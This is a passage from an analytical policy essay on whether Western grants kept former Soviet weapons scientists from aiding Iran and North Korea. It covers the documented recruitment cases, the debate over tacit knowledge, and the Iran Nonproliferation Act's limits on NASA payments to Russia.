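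The economist Ina Ganguli used the publication rule as a natural experiment in *Saving Soviet Science* (2011). Suppose two physicists of about the same age each published two papers in 1992. One had also published a paper in 1988, which qualified her for a grant, while the other's earlier paper came out in 1987, too early to count. They are otherwise very similar, so if their careers diverge after 1993, the grant is the likely cause.

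Ganguli found 543 scientists just above this cutoff and 386 just below it. On average, both groups had published about four papers between 1978 and 1986 and had started publishing in about 1976. A larger share of the eligible group came from Russia (71 percent against 64 percent).

Many eligible scientists never applied, and errors in matching names meant that some recipients seemed to fall below the cutoff. About 26 percent of the group above it received the grant, against 11 percent of the group below. Ganguli therefore had to scale up the difference between the groups:

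Effect of the grant = (gap in outcomes at the cutoff) ÷ (gap in the share receiving the grant)

Between 1998 and 2002, 55.4 percent of the scientists above the cutoff published at least one paper, compared with 49.5 percent of those below. Dividing this 5.9-point gap by the 14.8-point gap in the share who received the grant gives an effect of about 40 points on the chance of publishing. Ganguli's full estimate, which uses about 2,600 scientists and adjusts for how long they had been publishing, is 41 points.

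By the same method, the grant added 4.8 papers per scientist between 1994 and 2002, when the comparison group averaged 3.5. Each extra paper cost about $100. The effect on staying in science was small and uncertain up to 1997, and the 41-point increase appeared only after that. Ganguli suggests that the money supported people until conditions improved, kept them in touch with other researchers, or persuaded them that more grants would follow.

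An effect that large from a single payment of $500 is hard to believe. Her margin of error runs from roughly 7 points to more than 70, and she gets the large estimate by dividing a modest gap between the two groups by a small number. A simpler comparison of everyone just above and just below the cutoff, whether or not they took the money, shows that the eligible scientists published about 20 percent more a year, and even that result is only weakly significant. The direction of the effect seems more reliable than its size. The published version, *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli, 2017), reports over 28,000 recipients and again finds more publications, more people staying in science and lasting effects.

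The grants mattered most outside Moscow, where the $500 went further and scientists had fewer other ways to earn a living. Ganguli found that the grants made scientists there much more likely to stay in science, but found no effect in Moscow. Ball and Gerber had found that scientists outside the Moscow area were more willing than those in it to work in a hostile state. Together, these results are a reason to send money to provincial institutes first.

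But Ganguli did not study proliferation. She studied basic scientists, mostly at the Academy of Sciences and similar institutes, few of whom would have known how to build a weapon. She counted people as still in science if they had published at least one paper in an indexed journal, wherever they lived. She would therefore have counted an emigrant publishing from Boston as still in science, and probably would have counted someone working secretly for a foreign weapons program as having left.

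Her results on emigration are less favorable to the grants. She counted scientists as emigrants if they later published from a foreign address. The $500 grant had no clear effect on emigration overall. In Moscow it seemed to cut emigration by 32 percentage points, but only about 10 percent of the whole comparison group had emigrated. That estimate could be right only if the scientists whose eligibility depended on the cutoff were unusually likely to leave.

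A second grant may have encouraged scientists to emigrate. The foundation gave about 2,000 leading scientists an extra $1,000 to share among their research teams. Ganguli matched 1,027 of these leaders with similar scientists who had not received the extra money. Of those still publishing, 21 percent of the leaders later published from abroad, compared with about 16 percent of the others. She thinks the money probably kept the leaders productive enough to have a chance of moving abroad later. If so, a program can help scientists continue their careers and also make them more likely to emigrate, although a physicist who leaves for an American university is not a proliferation problem.

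### Where the scientists went

Most of the scientists who left their laboratories stayed in Russia. Schweitzer (2000), the ISTC's first director, wrote in *Swords into Market Shares* that tens of thousands of weapons workers had gone to look for work as traders and handymen in the cities, and that few had sold secrets. His account fits the Russian government's figures for science as a whole. By 1993 industrial science had 31 percent fewer researchers than in 1991, while the Academy of Sciences had lost only 6.5 percent.

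The best count of emigrants by destination is for the United States. *Does Immigration Help Diffuse Knowledge* (Ganguli, 2014) used the 2000 census to estimate that close to 10,000 Russian scientists and engineers had moved there during the 1990s. Others went to Israel and Europe. *Who Leaves and Who Stays*, also by Ganguli, followed more than 15,000 Russian scientists and found that the emigrants were younger, more often men, and more productive than those who stayed.

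Nothing comparable exists for the four states in the survey. The introduction to Tikhonov (2001), in *Russia's Nuclear and Missile Complex*, mentions one known attempt to emigrate by a large group, the Makeyev rocket specialists bound for North Korea in 1992, and cites no concrete evidence of any other emigration. The defense analyst Alexander Pikayev, who co-wrote the introduction, told reporters later in 2001 that many scientists had left the closed cities but had gone to the West, according to Dawn's *Leftover nuclear nightmares* (2001).

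These numbers help explain why almost nobody seems to have gone to Iran or North Korea, even though a fifth of scientists said they would consider going. Young men were probably the most likely to say yes, and young, productive men were also the most likely to get an offer from the West. Scientists who could leave Russia could usually find a better place to go. However, a census may miss scientists working on secret programs, because they would try not to be counted.

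Scientists could also sell their knowledge without moving abroad. Parrish and Robinson (2000) argued that brain drain increasingly meant training foreign specialists at institutes in the former Soviet Union. A scientist who taught missile design to Iranian students in St. Petersburg could truthfully have told Ball and Gerber that he would never consider moving to Iran.

### How many leaks the grants may have averted

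A simple formula turns the survey's percentages into a number of leaks:

Leaks averted = number of scientists × fall in willingness × share of willing people who would act

If the grants cut the share of scientists willing to work in one of the four states from 25 percent to 12 percent, the survey's figures, then they left 2,600 fewer people willing to go out of 20,000. That total is the top of the ISTC's estimate of Russia's core weapons researchers and close to the number the ISTC had paid by 1998.

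The survey provides no number for the last term, and people can mean many things by "consider." In 2016, 11 percent of the Russian public told a state pollster they were considering emigration, but over half of those who wanted to leave had not thought about how, according to The Moscow Times' *Nearly 10% of Russians Want to Emigrate* (2016). American scientists answer in the same way. The Association of American Universities' *Scientific Talent in America* cites a poll by *Nature* in which 80 percent of postdoctoral researchers said they were considering going elsewhere. Applications from US-based scientists for jobs abroad had risen by 32 percent.

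A low guess is that one willing person in a thousand would act, and a high guess is one in ten.

| Share of willing people who would act | Leaks averted |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20,000 × 0.13 × 0.001 = 2.6 |
| 10% | 20,000 × 0.13 × 0.1 = 260 |

The estimate varies a hundredfold depending on a number that nobody has measured. Uncertainty about the other two terms matters much less. If selection explains half of the gap in willingness, and only half of the 20,000 had useful weapons knowledge, the low and high estimates fall by a factor of four, to about 0.7 and 65.

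The emigration record makes the high guess hard to defend. Even among people with Western grants, 12 percent were willing to go, which would be 2,400 of the 20,000. If a tenth of them had acted, 240 weapons scientists would have gone to the four states despite the grants. Western governments were looking for such people and probably would not have missed so many. At the low guess, only two or three would have gone, and they might easily have escaped notice.

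At the low guess of one in a thousand, the roughly $175 million in ISTC projects up to July 1998 comes to about $67 million for each leak averted. That would still be cheap if a defection cost $100 billion. But most of the 20,000 could not have given a buyer a working bomb. The rate could also have been lower than one in a thousand, and at one in a hundred thousand the grants would probably have averted no leak at all.

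The formula also treats the people whom the grants persuaded as just as likely to act as everyone else who was willing. They were probably less likely to, since a modest research grant would most easily change the minds of people who had never been serious about leaving. If so, the grants averted fewer leaks than the formula gives, whichever guess is right.

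## What expertise got out, and how much of it can travel

The survey could not show how many scientists acted on their willingness to leave. Investigators and journalists have documented a handful of cases, mostly of people the Western programs had not reached. The damage those few could do depends on how much weapons knowledge one person or a small group can carry to another country.

### The missile specialists bound for North Korea

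The best-documented attempt began before the Soviet Union dissolved. In April 1991 a group of North Koreans approached Anatoly Rubtsov, a physicist from a secret Soviet missile plant, at a conference in Beijing. *How North Korea Built a Nuclear Arsenal* (Shuster, 2018) reports that they invited him to set up a research institute in North Korea and staff it with Russian engineers. In February 1992 Rubtsov began recruiting in Miass, home of the Makeyev bureau, posing as a government official. Reports of the pay he offered range from $1,200 to $4,000 a month. In August ten recruits traveled to North Korea to check that the jobs were real.

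Russian police stopped 32 engineers at a Moscow airport on 15 October and a second group on 5 November, bringing the total to 64, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Chronology of North Korea's Missile Trade and Developments*. The Office of Technology Assessment put the arrests in December, probably because the press reported them then. The authorities held the October group at a rest house near Moscow for two months, and by January 1993 its members were back in Miass. South Korean radio also reported that Russia had stopped 36 nuclear physicists at Khabarovsk, in the Russian Far East. That report is doubtful because Khabarovsk apparently had no scheduled flights to North Korea.

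Georgy Kunadze, a Russian deputy foreign minister, threatened to suspend diplomatic relations with North Korea, and it promised not to hire Russian missile and nuclear specialists. Kunadze later told Shuster that he had received only "mild assurances, and that was that". He said Russians who went to North Korea broke no Russian law, so the government could only reason with them.

Some of them probably did go. Yuri Solomonov, a prominent Russian missile designer, said in 2017 that Russian scientists had worked on the North Korean program in the 1990s. IOL's *Russian documents show designs similar to North Korean missiles*, a reprinted Washington Post investigation, reported that American, Russian and South Korean intelligence officials had reached the same conclusion about Makeyev staff. Neither account names anyone who went.

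Experts disagree about how much these people contributed. By 2000 nobody disputed the arrests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *N. Korean Missiles Have Russian Roots, Explosive Theory Suggests*, but some analysts thought Russian help had ended in the early 1990s. The German engineer Robert Schmucker believed that North Korea was only assembling Russian missiles. American intelligence agencies were skeptical. Lewis (2010) quoted a senior CIA official who warned against underrating North Korea's own engineers, though Lewis himself had grown more interested in Schmucker's theory. Arms Control Wonk's *What Is North Korea Capable Of?* (2009) said a Makeyev team had "pretty clearly" helped copy a Soviet missile. Schiller's *The Scope of Foreign Assistance to North Korea's Missile Program* (2019) also concluded, from launches, images and designs, that Russian engineers appeared to have helped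 directly. But a resemblance between two missiles is weak evidence of direct help, since it could also come from purchased drawings or parts.

The ISTC approved its first projects 17 months after the Makeyev engineers tried to leave in October 1992, so its grants could not have kept them at home. The bureau had American investors, who hoped to turn its submarine missiles into satellite launchers. IOL's account suggests that the bureau turned to North Korea after the Americans ran into legal obstacles, but it dates the arrests to the summer of 1993. The other accounts agree on 1992, before the investors signed their agreement in May 1993. Washington never granted the arms control waiver that the venture needed, and the project had failed by the spring of 1995. Its failure may have encouraged later trips, but it came too late to explain the first attempt.

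Similar allegations concern Ukraine. Yuzhmash lost much of its Russian business in 2014, the year Sea Launch stopped flying, and by 2017 its workforce had shrunk to a sixth of its former size. A union organizer told Shuster that many workers had gone abroad over the years, including to North Korea, Iran and Pakistan. One rocket scientist agreed through an intermediary to talk to Shuster about his work in Pyongyang, then changed his mind. A UN panel of experts found no weapons scientist who had gone there, but Russia had not answered the panel's request for names and passport numbers.

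### Vyacheslav Danilenko and Iran

In 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programs for the United Nations, reported that an outside expert had given important technical help to Iran's nuclear program. Other sources identified him as Vyacheslav Danilenko, who had worked at the Chelyabinsk-70 weapons laboratory for three decades, until 1989. Danilenko denied helping the program and said his work at the laboratory was unrelated to nuclear weapons. His employment there is established, but what he did for Iran is disputed. His denial is hard to test from outside, and anyone in his position would have had reason to make it.

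In The Diplomat's *Spotting Nuclear Weapons Scientists* (2011), Sharon Weiner used Danilenko's case to explain a gap in the American programs, which paid only experts whose institutes still employed them. Danilenko had left before any of the programs existed. She added that the programs were based on the assumption that a scientist would sell secrets by moving abroad, and so gave too little attention to internet contacts and to what scientists presented at conferences in places like Iran.

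### Training Iranians in Russia

Iran could also send students to learn from Russian experts. The United States protested repeatedly that Iranians were learning missile technology at Baltic State Technical University in St. Petersburg. In July 1998 the Russian Federal Security Service closed the university's program for Iranian students on grounds of national security. Parrish and Robinson (2000) describe the program and its closure in *Efforts to Strengthen Export Controls and Combat Illicit Trafficking and Brain Drain*, but do not say how many students took part or whether any later built missiles. The closure suggests that Russian officials considered the training sensitive, though they may also have wanted to end the American protests.

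Western sources made the same accusation against Bauman Moscow State Technical University. Researchers from Parrish and Robinson's institute spoke to its teachers in September 1999 and found little understanding of nonproliferation among them. Parrish and Robinson concluded that the risk remained high.

The American programs do not appear to have targeted technical universities for funding. Paying their teachers might not have helped much anyway, because grant work was usually part-time.

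Also in July 1998, the security service admitted that two Russian air-defense missile firms had sent employees to work in Iran on false papers to get around travel restrictions. The firms had arranged this themselves, so grants to the engineers might have made no difference. Whether Washington could restrain such firms by putting conditions on its payments to the Russian state is a separate question.

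### The biological weapons scientists

Jonathan Tucker, who studied chemical and biological weapons, collected many of the known cases in "Bioweapons from Russia," a 1999 article in *Issues in Science and Technology*. One concerned Igor Domaradskij, a former director of the institute at Obolensk. By his own account, he was desperate for work when he offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow in March 1992. In May 1993 he made a similar offer to the president of Kalmykia, a republic inside Russia. Neither replied. His account is fairly credible because it reflects badly on him, and it shows that a senior scientist could be willing to sell his expertise and still find no buyer.

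Iran, however, was looking for such people. The New York Times reported in December 1998 that Iran had offered former biological weapons scientists as much as $5,000 a month. Most of them refused, but the Russians it interviewed said that at least five colleagues had gone to work in Iran. An Iranian opposition group claimed that several Russians had signed up, some on one-year contracts, though the group had an interest in making Iran's program look dangerous.

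Shalkovskyi (2002), in *An Analysis of the Brain Drain Phenomenon*, concluded that chemical and biological experts did leave Russia for weapons work abroad, but only "to a very limited degree", and that Iran and Syria had hired some of them. Shalkovskyi, a Ukrainian diplomat writing a thesis at an American naval college, worked from published sources, so his conclusion is a reasonable summary of the press reports but not independent confirmation of them.

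Far more of these scientists went to the West. The Soviet program had operated largely through Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian drug maker. Tucker cited an estimate by Andrew Weber, a Pentagon official, that about 300 former Biopreparat scientists had emigrated to the United States, Europe and elsewhere. Shalkovskyi attributed a figure of 3,000 to Weber, which is probably an error, since Biopreparat employed only about 9,000 scientists and engineers. Nobody knew how many had gone to hostile states. The most consequential known departures helped Western governments, because senior scientists who defected in 1989 and 1992 revealed the full size of the Soviet program.

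The grants reached few biologists. In 1996 only 4 percent of ISTC projects involved former biological weapons specialists, and by 1999 biologists made up 1,055 of the 17,800 scientists receiving its grants. Those 1,055 amount to about one for every nine scientists and engineers who had worked at Biopreparat. Tucker does not say whether any of the five who reportedly went to Iran had held a grant.

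Grants paid $400 to $700 a month, far less than Iran's best offers, yet most of the people Iran approached refused. According to Tucker, this was because few Russians wanted to leave their families and live in an alien culture. Shalkovskyi added that the security service could stop people from traveling, and cited an estimate that ten scientists took other work inside Russia for every one who emigrated. Parachini and colleagues likewise thought barriers and disincentives had kept the number of cases low, which supports the National Research Council's view that the grants deserve only part of the credit.

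Tucker also suspected that some scientists were "moonlighting by modem", helping foreign weapons projects by email or fax from their own institutes, but he offered no confirmed case.

### Whom the money had missed

None of these accounts identifies anyone who sold weapons knowledge while receiving a Western grant. This could mean that the grants worked, that they went mainly to people whom Iran and North Korea were not trying to recruit, or that nobody checked suspects' names against the lists of grant holders. The known cases involved people whom the programs could not pay or seldom paid: engineers who tried to leave before the grants began, a man who had left his institute, teachers at technical universities, and biologists. A larger grant to a physicist at Arzamas-16 would not have changed any of these cases.

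China hardly figures in the survey or in the design of the grants, but it may have hired more people than the other buyers combined. The Wisconsin Project's *Russia Transfer of Missiles, Missile Technology and Submarines Reported by the Press* lists a report that in 1993 Russian weapons complexes allowed China to recruit as many as a thousand technicians, scientists and engineers. Nobody seems to have verified that number, and it may include people China only approached. If the complexes allowed the recruiting, it was closer to an export deal than a leak, and grants to individuals were the wrong way to stop it.

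### The argument that knowledge stays behind

Some scholars think that Western governments exaggerated the danger from individual scientists. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who study the sociology of technology, interviewed American nuclear weapons designers and argued in 1995 that much of their skill was tacit. Designers learned judgment by working on real weapons beside more experienced colleagues. If nobody designed weapons for a generation, they argued, much of that skill would disappear and a later team would have to reinvent it, even if it had the old documents.

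Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) extended the argument to biological weapons. Living organisms behave differently from one laboratory to the next, so a process that works in one may fail in another. The necessary skills are also spread among many people and depend on how managers organize their work. Kathleen Vogel similarly argued that American intelligence analysts concentrated on materials, equipment and individual experts, and neglected the working conditions that make expertise useful. On this view, a scientist who moves to Tehran takes only part of his old institute's expertise, and may find that it doesn't work there.

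The usual reply is that the buyer may need only that part. Iran and North Korea already had their own engineers, and an experienced adviser could tell them which approaches his former institute had tried and abandoned. Shalkovskyi thought former Soviet experts could save a country years of experiments. Viktor Moisa, a retired Ukrainian rocket scientist, told Shuster that North Korea would need many years to learn on its own how to copy one Soviet engine. With a team of Soviet-trained professionals, he said, "We could do it in a year and a half." His estimate was for a team, so it doesn't show that one adviser would save as much time.

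If each side is right, the known cases should look different.

| | If knowledge stays with teams | If one adviser can save years |
|---|---|---|
| Whom a buyer recruits | A group with complementary skills | One or two senior people |
| When results appear | Long after the help, once the buyer has built up its own industry | Soon after the help begins |
| Who benefits | Mainly countries with capable engineers and factories | Weaker countries too |

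North Korea seems to have wanted to recruit a whole team. A Russian security official quoted by IOL said that North Korean agents had chosen people from across the Makeyev production line. Rubtsov's proposed institute would have kept such a group together, and a single adviser in Pyongyang could not have replaced it.

The results also came late. North Korea first successfully tested a missile closely resembling a Makeyev design in June 2016, almost 24 years after the airport arrests. The analysts in IOL's account thought the country had lacked the materials, engineering expertise and machine tools to use the designs earlier. The delay only partly supports the tacit-knowledge argument, because a country can buy machine tools. India's slow progress with its cryogenic engine fits the same pattern.

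North Korea's success is the strongest evidence on the other side. The German researcher Joachim Krause told the Los Angeles Times that richer countries, including Egypt, South Africa and Brazil, had tried to develop such missiles and failed. North Korea also needed fewer flight tests than other countries. Foreign help seems the most likely reason, but that help need not have been advice. If Schmucker was right that the parts were Russian, North Korea bought parts it lacked the skills to make, which fits the tacit-knowledge argument quite well.

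Danilenko is the best example of one adviser who may have mattered, because the inspectors considered his help important. Yet in 2011, more than two decades after he left Chelyabinsk-70, they still said only that Iran might be close to being able to develop a weapon. Nobody can say how much later Iran would have reached that point without him.

The claims about Iran's biologists look weaker with time. The Sunday Times reported in 1995 that Iran had made a "quantum leap forward" by hiring Russians. But according to a table that Shalkovskyi drew from Russia's foreign intelligence service, by 1999 Iran had produced only small quantities of biological weapons and tested none. Russia had a reason to play down what its scientists had done, so the table is only moderate evidence that the recruits achieved little.

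On the whole, the cases better support the tacit-knowledge argument that a few emigrants are unlikely to give a country a weapon it could not otherwise build. The argument that a single adviser can matter still holds, but only for a country with a working program that is stuck on a particular problem. Both judgments are tentative because investigators are more likely to notice a large group at an airport than one consultant with an ordinary visa, so a very successful adviser might never have appeared in the record.

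The tacit-knowledge argument also makes training look more dangerous than emigration. The host country loses an emigrant's skills when he leaves or retires, whereas students who learn by practice can go home in groups and teach others. So the class in St. Petersburg may have mattered more than the few scientists said to have gone to Iran, although Western officials built their programs around the fear that scientists would leave.

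It also complicates the case for the grants. If teams hold the knowledge, then the layoffs that alarmed Western governments in the 1990s destroyed some of it by breaking up those teams. Grants that kept a team together made its members less desperate, but they also preserved the kind of team that North Korea had tried to hire.

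## Did making payments conditional stop Russian missile help to Iran?

Iran got help from Russia through contracts with Russian institutes as well as through students and visiting engineers. A government can forbid a contract more easily than it can stop a scientist from talking. To put pressure on Russia, Congress in 2000 made most further NASA payments for Russian work on the space station conditional on Russia's record with Iran. Russia tightened its export laws in these years, but American intelligence agencies were still reporting Russian missile help to Iran in 2006.

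### What the institutes sold

According to Squassoni and Smith, reports of Russian missile help to Iran surfaced in 1996. The reports described training, laser and testing equipment, machine tools, maintenance manuals, and technology for guidance, engines and fuel. Press reports collected by the Wisconsin Project identify some of the sellers. In 1996 the Central Aerohydrodynamic Institute and the state arms exporter Rosvooruzhenie agreed to build a wind tunnel for the Shahid Hemmat Industrial Group, part of Iran's state arms industry. That year Inor, a Russian research and production center, arranged to supply the group with maraging steel, an exceptionally strong alloy. In 1997 several institutes, including Bauman University, reportedly helped develop the guidance and engines of the Shahab-3, a missile that could reach Israel.

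Some of the sales were small, such as an Inor contract for 240 kilograms of steel alloy and some foil for shielding guidance equipment. Another seller, Europalace 2000, was a front company, and its 22 tons of missile-grade steel got no farther than Azerbaijan.

In 1998 the press accused the Federal Security Service of recruiting experts to teach missile technology in Iran. That same year, the service closed the St. Petersburg program for Iranian students. The accusation is unconfirmed, but if it was true, some of the officials responsible for stopping missile help to Iran were organizing it, and NASA's payments to the Russian space agency gave them no reason to stop.

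### Sanctions on ten organizations

The Clinton administration had been trying to stop Russian missile help to Iran since January 1997, according to *Clinton Vetoes Sanctions Bill; Sets, Imposes New Sanctions on Russia* (Diamond, 1998). Early in 1998 CIA director George Tenet told senators that this help had moved Iran's missile program further ahead than his agency had estimated. Congress grew impatient, and by June both houses had passed a bill requiring at least two years of sanctions on any foreign company or person if "credible information" indicated that they had helped the program. The votes were 90 to 4 in the Senate and 392 to 22 in the House.

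Clinton vetoed the bill on 23 June. Clinton (1998), in *Message to the House of Representatives Returning Without Approval Legislation*, called the standard of evidence "unworkably low" and said a few grams of aluminum powder would bring the same penalty as a major transfer. He also argued that Russia was making progress. In January its government had issued a "catch-all" order, which let officials stop any export meant for a missile or weapons program, and in May it had published detailed rules to carry the order out.

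Diamond noticed that each Russian decree came just before Congress was due to act on the bill. The timing is good evidence that Moscow was paying attention to the threat of sanctions. But a government that only wanted to prevent a vote would also have issued decrees at those moments, then enforced them weakly.

On 15 July 1998 Russia named nine organizations that it would investigate for illegal exports, and later that day the White House announced sanctions on seven of them. The House then postponed its vote to override the veto. Also on 15 July, the Rumsfeld Commission, which Congress had set up to assess the missile threat, reported that Russian help had "greatly accelerated" Iran's program. According to the Arms Control Association, the commission unanimously agreed that Iran could threaten the United States with a missile within five years of deciding to build one. Iran first flew the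 Shahab-3 a week later.

The seven included Baltic State Technical University and Glavkosmos, the company that had lost most of its Indian contract in 1993. All seven could no longer export to the United States or receive American government contracts and aid. Clinton imposed the penalties under a new executive order, which dropped the earlier requirement to prove that an exporter had known what its goods were for. In his veto message, he had complained that the bill could punish companies that had not known. But unlike the bill, the order let the administration choose whom to punish, so it could spare firms whose cooperation it wanted.

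In a determination dated 8 January 1999, the U.S. government penalized three more organizations: the Moscow Aviation Institute, Mendeleyev University of Chemical Technology, and NIKIET, an institute that designed reactors (Federal Register, 1999). It accused only the aviation institute of helping with missiles, by providing flight control technology, while the allegations against the other two concerned nuclear work, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Sanctions Russian Entities for Iranian Dealings* (1999). The White House stressed in *Trade Penalties Against Three Russian Entities* (1999) that the penalties did not apply to the Russian government.

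By then American officials thought the Russian controls were failing. James Rubin of the State Department said there had been "a significant amount of success" at first but "a steady deterioration" since. Robert Gallucci, the American envoy for nonproliferation, complained that Russia had prosecuted none of the nine organizations it had named in July. The Russian Foreign Ministry called the new allegations "completely groundless". But The Washington Post quoted Yuri Maslyukov, a first deputy prime minister, as saying that some of the American cases had "turned out to be true", an admission that matters because he had no obvious reason to make it.

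The penalties also damaged scientific ties that other American programs were trying to build. Times Higher Education reported that professors at Mendeleyev University feared for their links with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of California, Berkeley. If the American accusation was right, the university had worked with Iran despite those links.

### What Section 6 barred

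The *Iran Nonproliferation Act of 2000* passed both houses unanimously, and Clinton signed it on 14 March. It required the president to report twice a year on every foreign person or company that had sent sensitive technology to Iran since the start of 1999. He could sanction those he named, and had to explain to Congress why if he did not. Clinton (2000) noted in *Statement on Signing the Iran Nonproliferation Act of 2000* that the government had already penalized Russian organizations ten times over Iran.

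Section 6 dealt with the space station. James Sensenbrenner, who chaired the House Science Committee, said it was there because of published reports that organizations belonging to the Russian Space Agency were violating the MTCR. It barred "extraordinary payments", in cash or in kind, to the agency, any organization under its control, or any other part of the Russian government. The term covered two kinds of payment:

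- payment for station work that Russia had promised to do at its own expense;
- payment for any other station work, or for goods and services for human space flight, unless a contract in force on 1 January 1999 already required it.

NASA could therefore keep paying under its old contracts but could sign almost nothing new. Rosenow and Whiting (2005), in *Reevaluating the Process*, found that a significant part of the original $400 million contract was still unspent when the law passed. A Russian company could not escape the ban by leaving the space agency, because the law still treated any organization that had once belonged to the agency as part of it.

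The president could lift the ban for a fiscal year by finding that all of the following were true:

1. Russia's policy was to oppose the spread to Iran of weapons of mass destruction and missiles able to deliver them.
2. The Russian government, including its police, export and intelligence agencies, had shown and was still showing a sustained commitment to finding and preventing transfers that could materially help Iran build such weapons or missiles.
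3. Neither the space agency nor any organization under its control had made a reportable transfer to Iran in the previous year.

A transfer did not count against Russia if the president determined that it was innocent or unimportant, or that Moscow had imposed "meaningful penalties" on the seller. Russia could therefore have cleared its record by punishing offenders. The president had to notify Congress at least five days before making the determination, and then justify it in writing.

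There were three exceptions, each with its own conditions:

- **Crew safety.** NASA could pay if the president told Congress in writing that the money was necessary to prevent "imminent loss of life" or grievous injury aboard the station. He then had 30 days to report on how NASA would avoid needing such a payment again.
- **The Service Module.** NASA could pay to build, test, launch and maintain this Russian-built section, which provided life support and kept the station in orbit.
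- **Docking hardware.** NASA could spend up to $14 million on a Russian pressure dome and docking equipment for American modules.

The last two required five days' notice and fair value for the money. They also applied only if the president had no credible information that the recipient had made a reportable transfer and no report under the Act had named the recipient.

Clinton gave notice of the $14 million payment on 29 June 2000 in his *Letter to Congressional Leaders Reporting on a Payment*, certifying that no report had been made and that he had no credible information against the recipient. The first statement was true but meant little, because the administration still had not submitted its first report, which had been due on 12 June.

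### Why no president certified Russia

Benjamin Gilman, the House committee chairman who had introduced the bill, held a hearing in October 2000 and accused the administration of acting "as if the law did not exist". According to Gilman (2000), it had by then missed a second deadline, and nobody in the executive branch was working full time on the reports. He also said NASA had read the crew safety exception so broadly that almost any purchase improving safety would qualify. Gilman was defending his own law against an administration that had threatened to veto it, but the State Department confirmed the delay when it told his committee that it hoped to finish the first report by December.

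He also said that about 400 organizations belonged to the Russian space agency, all of which had to be clean before NASA could buy anything new. A small calculation shows how demanding that was. Suppose each organization had a 99 percent chance of making no reportable transfer in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that all 400 did so would be

0.99^400 ≈ 0.018, or about 2 percent.

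If each organization had a 99.9 percent chance, the figure would rise to about 67 percent. The space agency could improve the odds by policing its companies, and because of the allowance for "meaningful penalties", a single illegal sale would not necessarily have blocked the payments. But the agency could not control the finding about the whole Russian government.

Neither Clinton nor George W. Bush ever made the determination. The Congressional Research Service's *Extending NASA's Exemption from the Iran, North Korea, and Syria Nonproliferation Act* (2008) gives the common explanation, that the president could not honestly have certified an end to Russian sales. Later presidents do not appear to have made it either. SpaceNews reported in 2023 that NASA still needed Congress to extend a waiver before it could pay Russia. The question has since become less pressing because the United States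 and Russia swap seats to the station without exchanging money. They renewed that arrangement in July 2026, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Russia Agrees to ISS Operations, Seat-Swaps, Through 2030*.

### Whether Russian conduct changed

Russian export control law did improve. Russia set up an Export Control Commission in January 2001 and gave its export control department enforcement powers in July 2002. By 2003 it had also updated seven lists of controlled goods and extended its controls to intangible transfers, meaning knowledge passed on without any goods. These include teaching, which earlier rules had largely missed. Stephen Pifer, the State Department official who listed these steps, credited cooperation with Russia in general and did not mention the Act. The commission was also not entirely new, since Russia had announced one of the same name in July 1998.

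The better evidence for Section 6 concerns the space agency. The law's supporters argued that it gave the agency a strong financial reason to support export controls. According to the State Department, Yuri Koptev introduced significant security controls at many of the agency's organizations. Koptev was also Russia's special representative on nonproliferation, so the official with the most to gain from NASA was well placed to argue for export controls in Moscow. But nobody has published a comparison of sales by the agency's companies before and after the new controls.

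The evidence that it did not is more direct. The CIA reported that in 2003 Russian organizations were still supplying missile goods and know-how to Iran, and it called lax enforcement "a serious concern". It said earlier Russian help had sped up development of the Shahab-3, while the continuing help supported new missiles and made Iran less dependent on imports. The American intelligence report for 2006 used much of the same wording, so it may contain little new evidence. Neither report gave quantities, so the help could have shrunk considerably without either report showing it.

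Russia denied the charge throughout. HeraldNet's *Russia bristles at CIA report* describes a Foreign Ministry statement, issued some months after the September 2001 attacks, that Russia "strictly meets" its obligations on sensitive exports. That denial is hard to believe after Maslyukov's admission in 1999, although the CIA's public reports did not include the underlying evidence.

Section 6 also gave several of the likely sellers no reason to change. Critics of the law pointed to the Ministry of Defense and the Ministry of Atomic Energy, which had their own dealings with Iran and did not depend on NASA. When Washington sanctioned NIKIET in 1999, its former head, Yevgeny Adamov, was atomic energy minister and was discussing more reactors with Tehran. The CIA's *Unclassified Report to Congress on the Acquisition of Technology* (2002) found that Russian organizations were still working with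 Iranian research centers on the nuclear fuel cycle in early 2001. Three of the ten sanctioned organizations were universities, which were unlikely to worry much about losing space station contracts.

American agencies other than NASA could also go on paying Russia. Rosenow and Whiting pointed out that the Act did not mention the much larger dealings of the Defense and Energy departments. They were Harvard graduate students writing for a NASA manager who wanted relief from the law, which is a reason to discount their claim that almost everyone considered it a failure. But two of the experts they interviewed had no such interest. Graham Allison, a Harvard scholar of nuclear policy, told them that the Act had been "limitedly effective except against the ISS". John Holdren, a physicist and arms control specialist, thought the issues were much larger than the space station, which Washington was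 using as leverage. Both were thinking mainly of Iran's nuclear program, so their views are weaker evidence about missiles.

Neither paying Russia nor withholding new payments was enough to stop the missile help to Iran. Most of the contracts reported in the press date from 1996 to 1998, when NASA was paying Russia, and American officials continued to report missile help after new payments had stopped.

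### The slow Shahab-3

Supporters of the law could point to Iran's slow progress. In early 1999 the CIA reported that Iran had begun producing the Shahab-3 missile. By late 2005 Iran claimed the missile was operational but had not fielded it in any quantity. Squassoni and Smith judged that the program had moved more slowly than analysts expected in 1998.

A cut in Russian help could explain this, but so could several other things. The State Department described the missile as "largely derived" from North Korean technology, and Section 6 did not affect North Korea's sales. Iran may also have lacked the tacit knowledge to turn a few prototypes into a production line. The forecasts probably also exaggerated what countries like Iran could do. Years after the Rumsfeld Commission, the Arms Control Association's *Rumsfeld Reprise?* observed that none of the countries the commission had warned about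 had flown a missile with even half the range of an intercontinental one. Those countries included North Korea, which had no role in the space station and so did not face the threat of losing one.

Some later evidence suggests that Iran was short of foreign help. In December 2012 the Congressional Research Service doubted that Iran was getting enough help from Russia or China to test an intercontinental missile by 2015, according to Forward's *Iran's Missiles Lag Behind U.S. Fears*. It also noted that international sanctions had made parts harder to buy. Congress had been allowing NASA to pay Russia since 2005, so Section 6 is unlikely to explain the shortage.

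### Why the bargain over India went better

Russia gave up its sale of rocket technology to India in 1993 after a few months of bargaining, in return for space money. The same inducement did much less to stop Russian missile help to Iran.

The biggest difference was the number of sellers. In 1993 Yeltsin had to change only one state company's contract. Iran got help from institutes, universities and front companies, and the Russian government may not have known about some of them. Stopping it would have taken years of inspections, prosecutions and border checks by agencies that received nothing from NASA.

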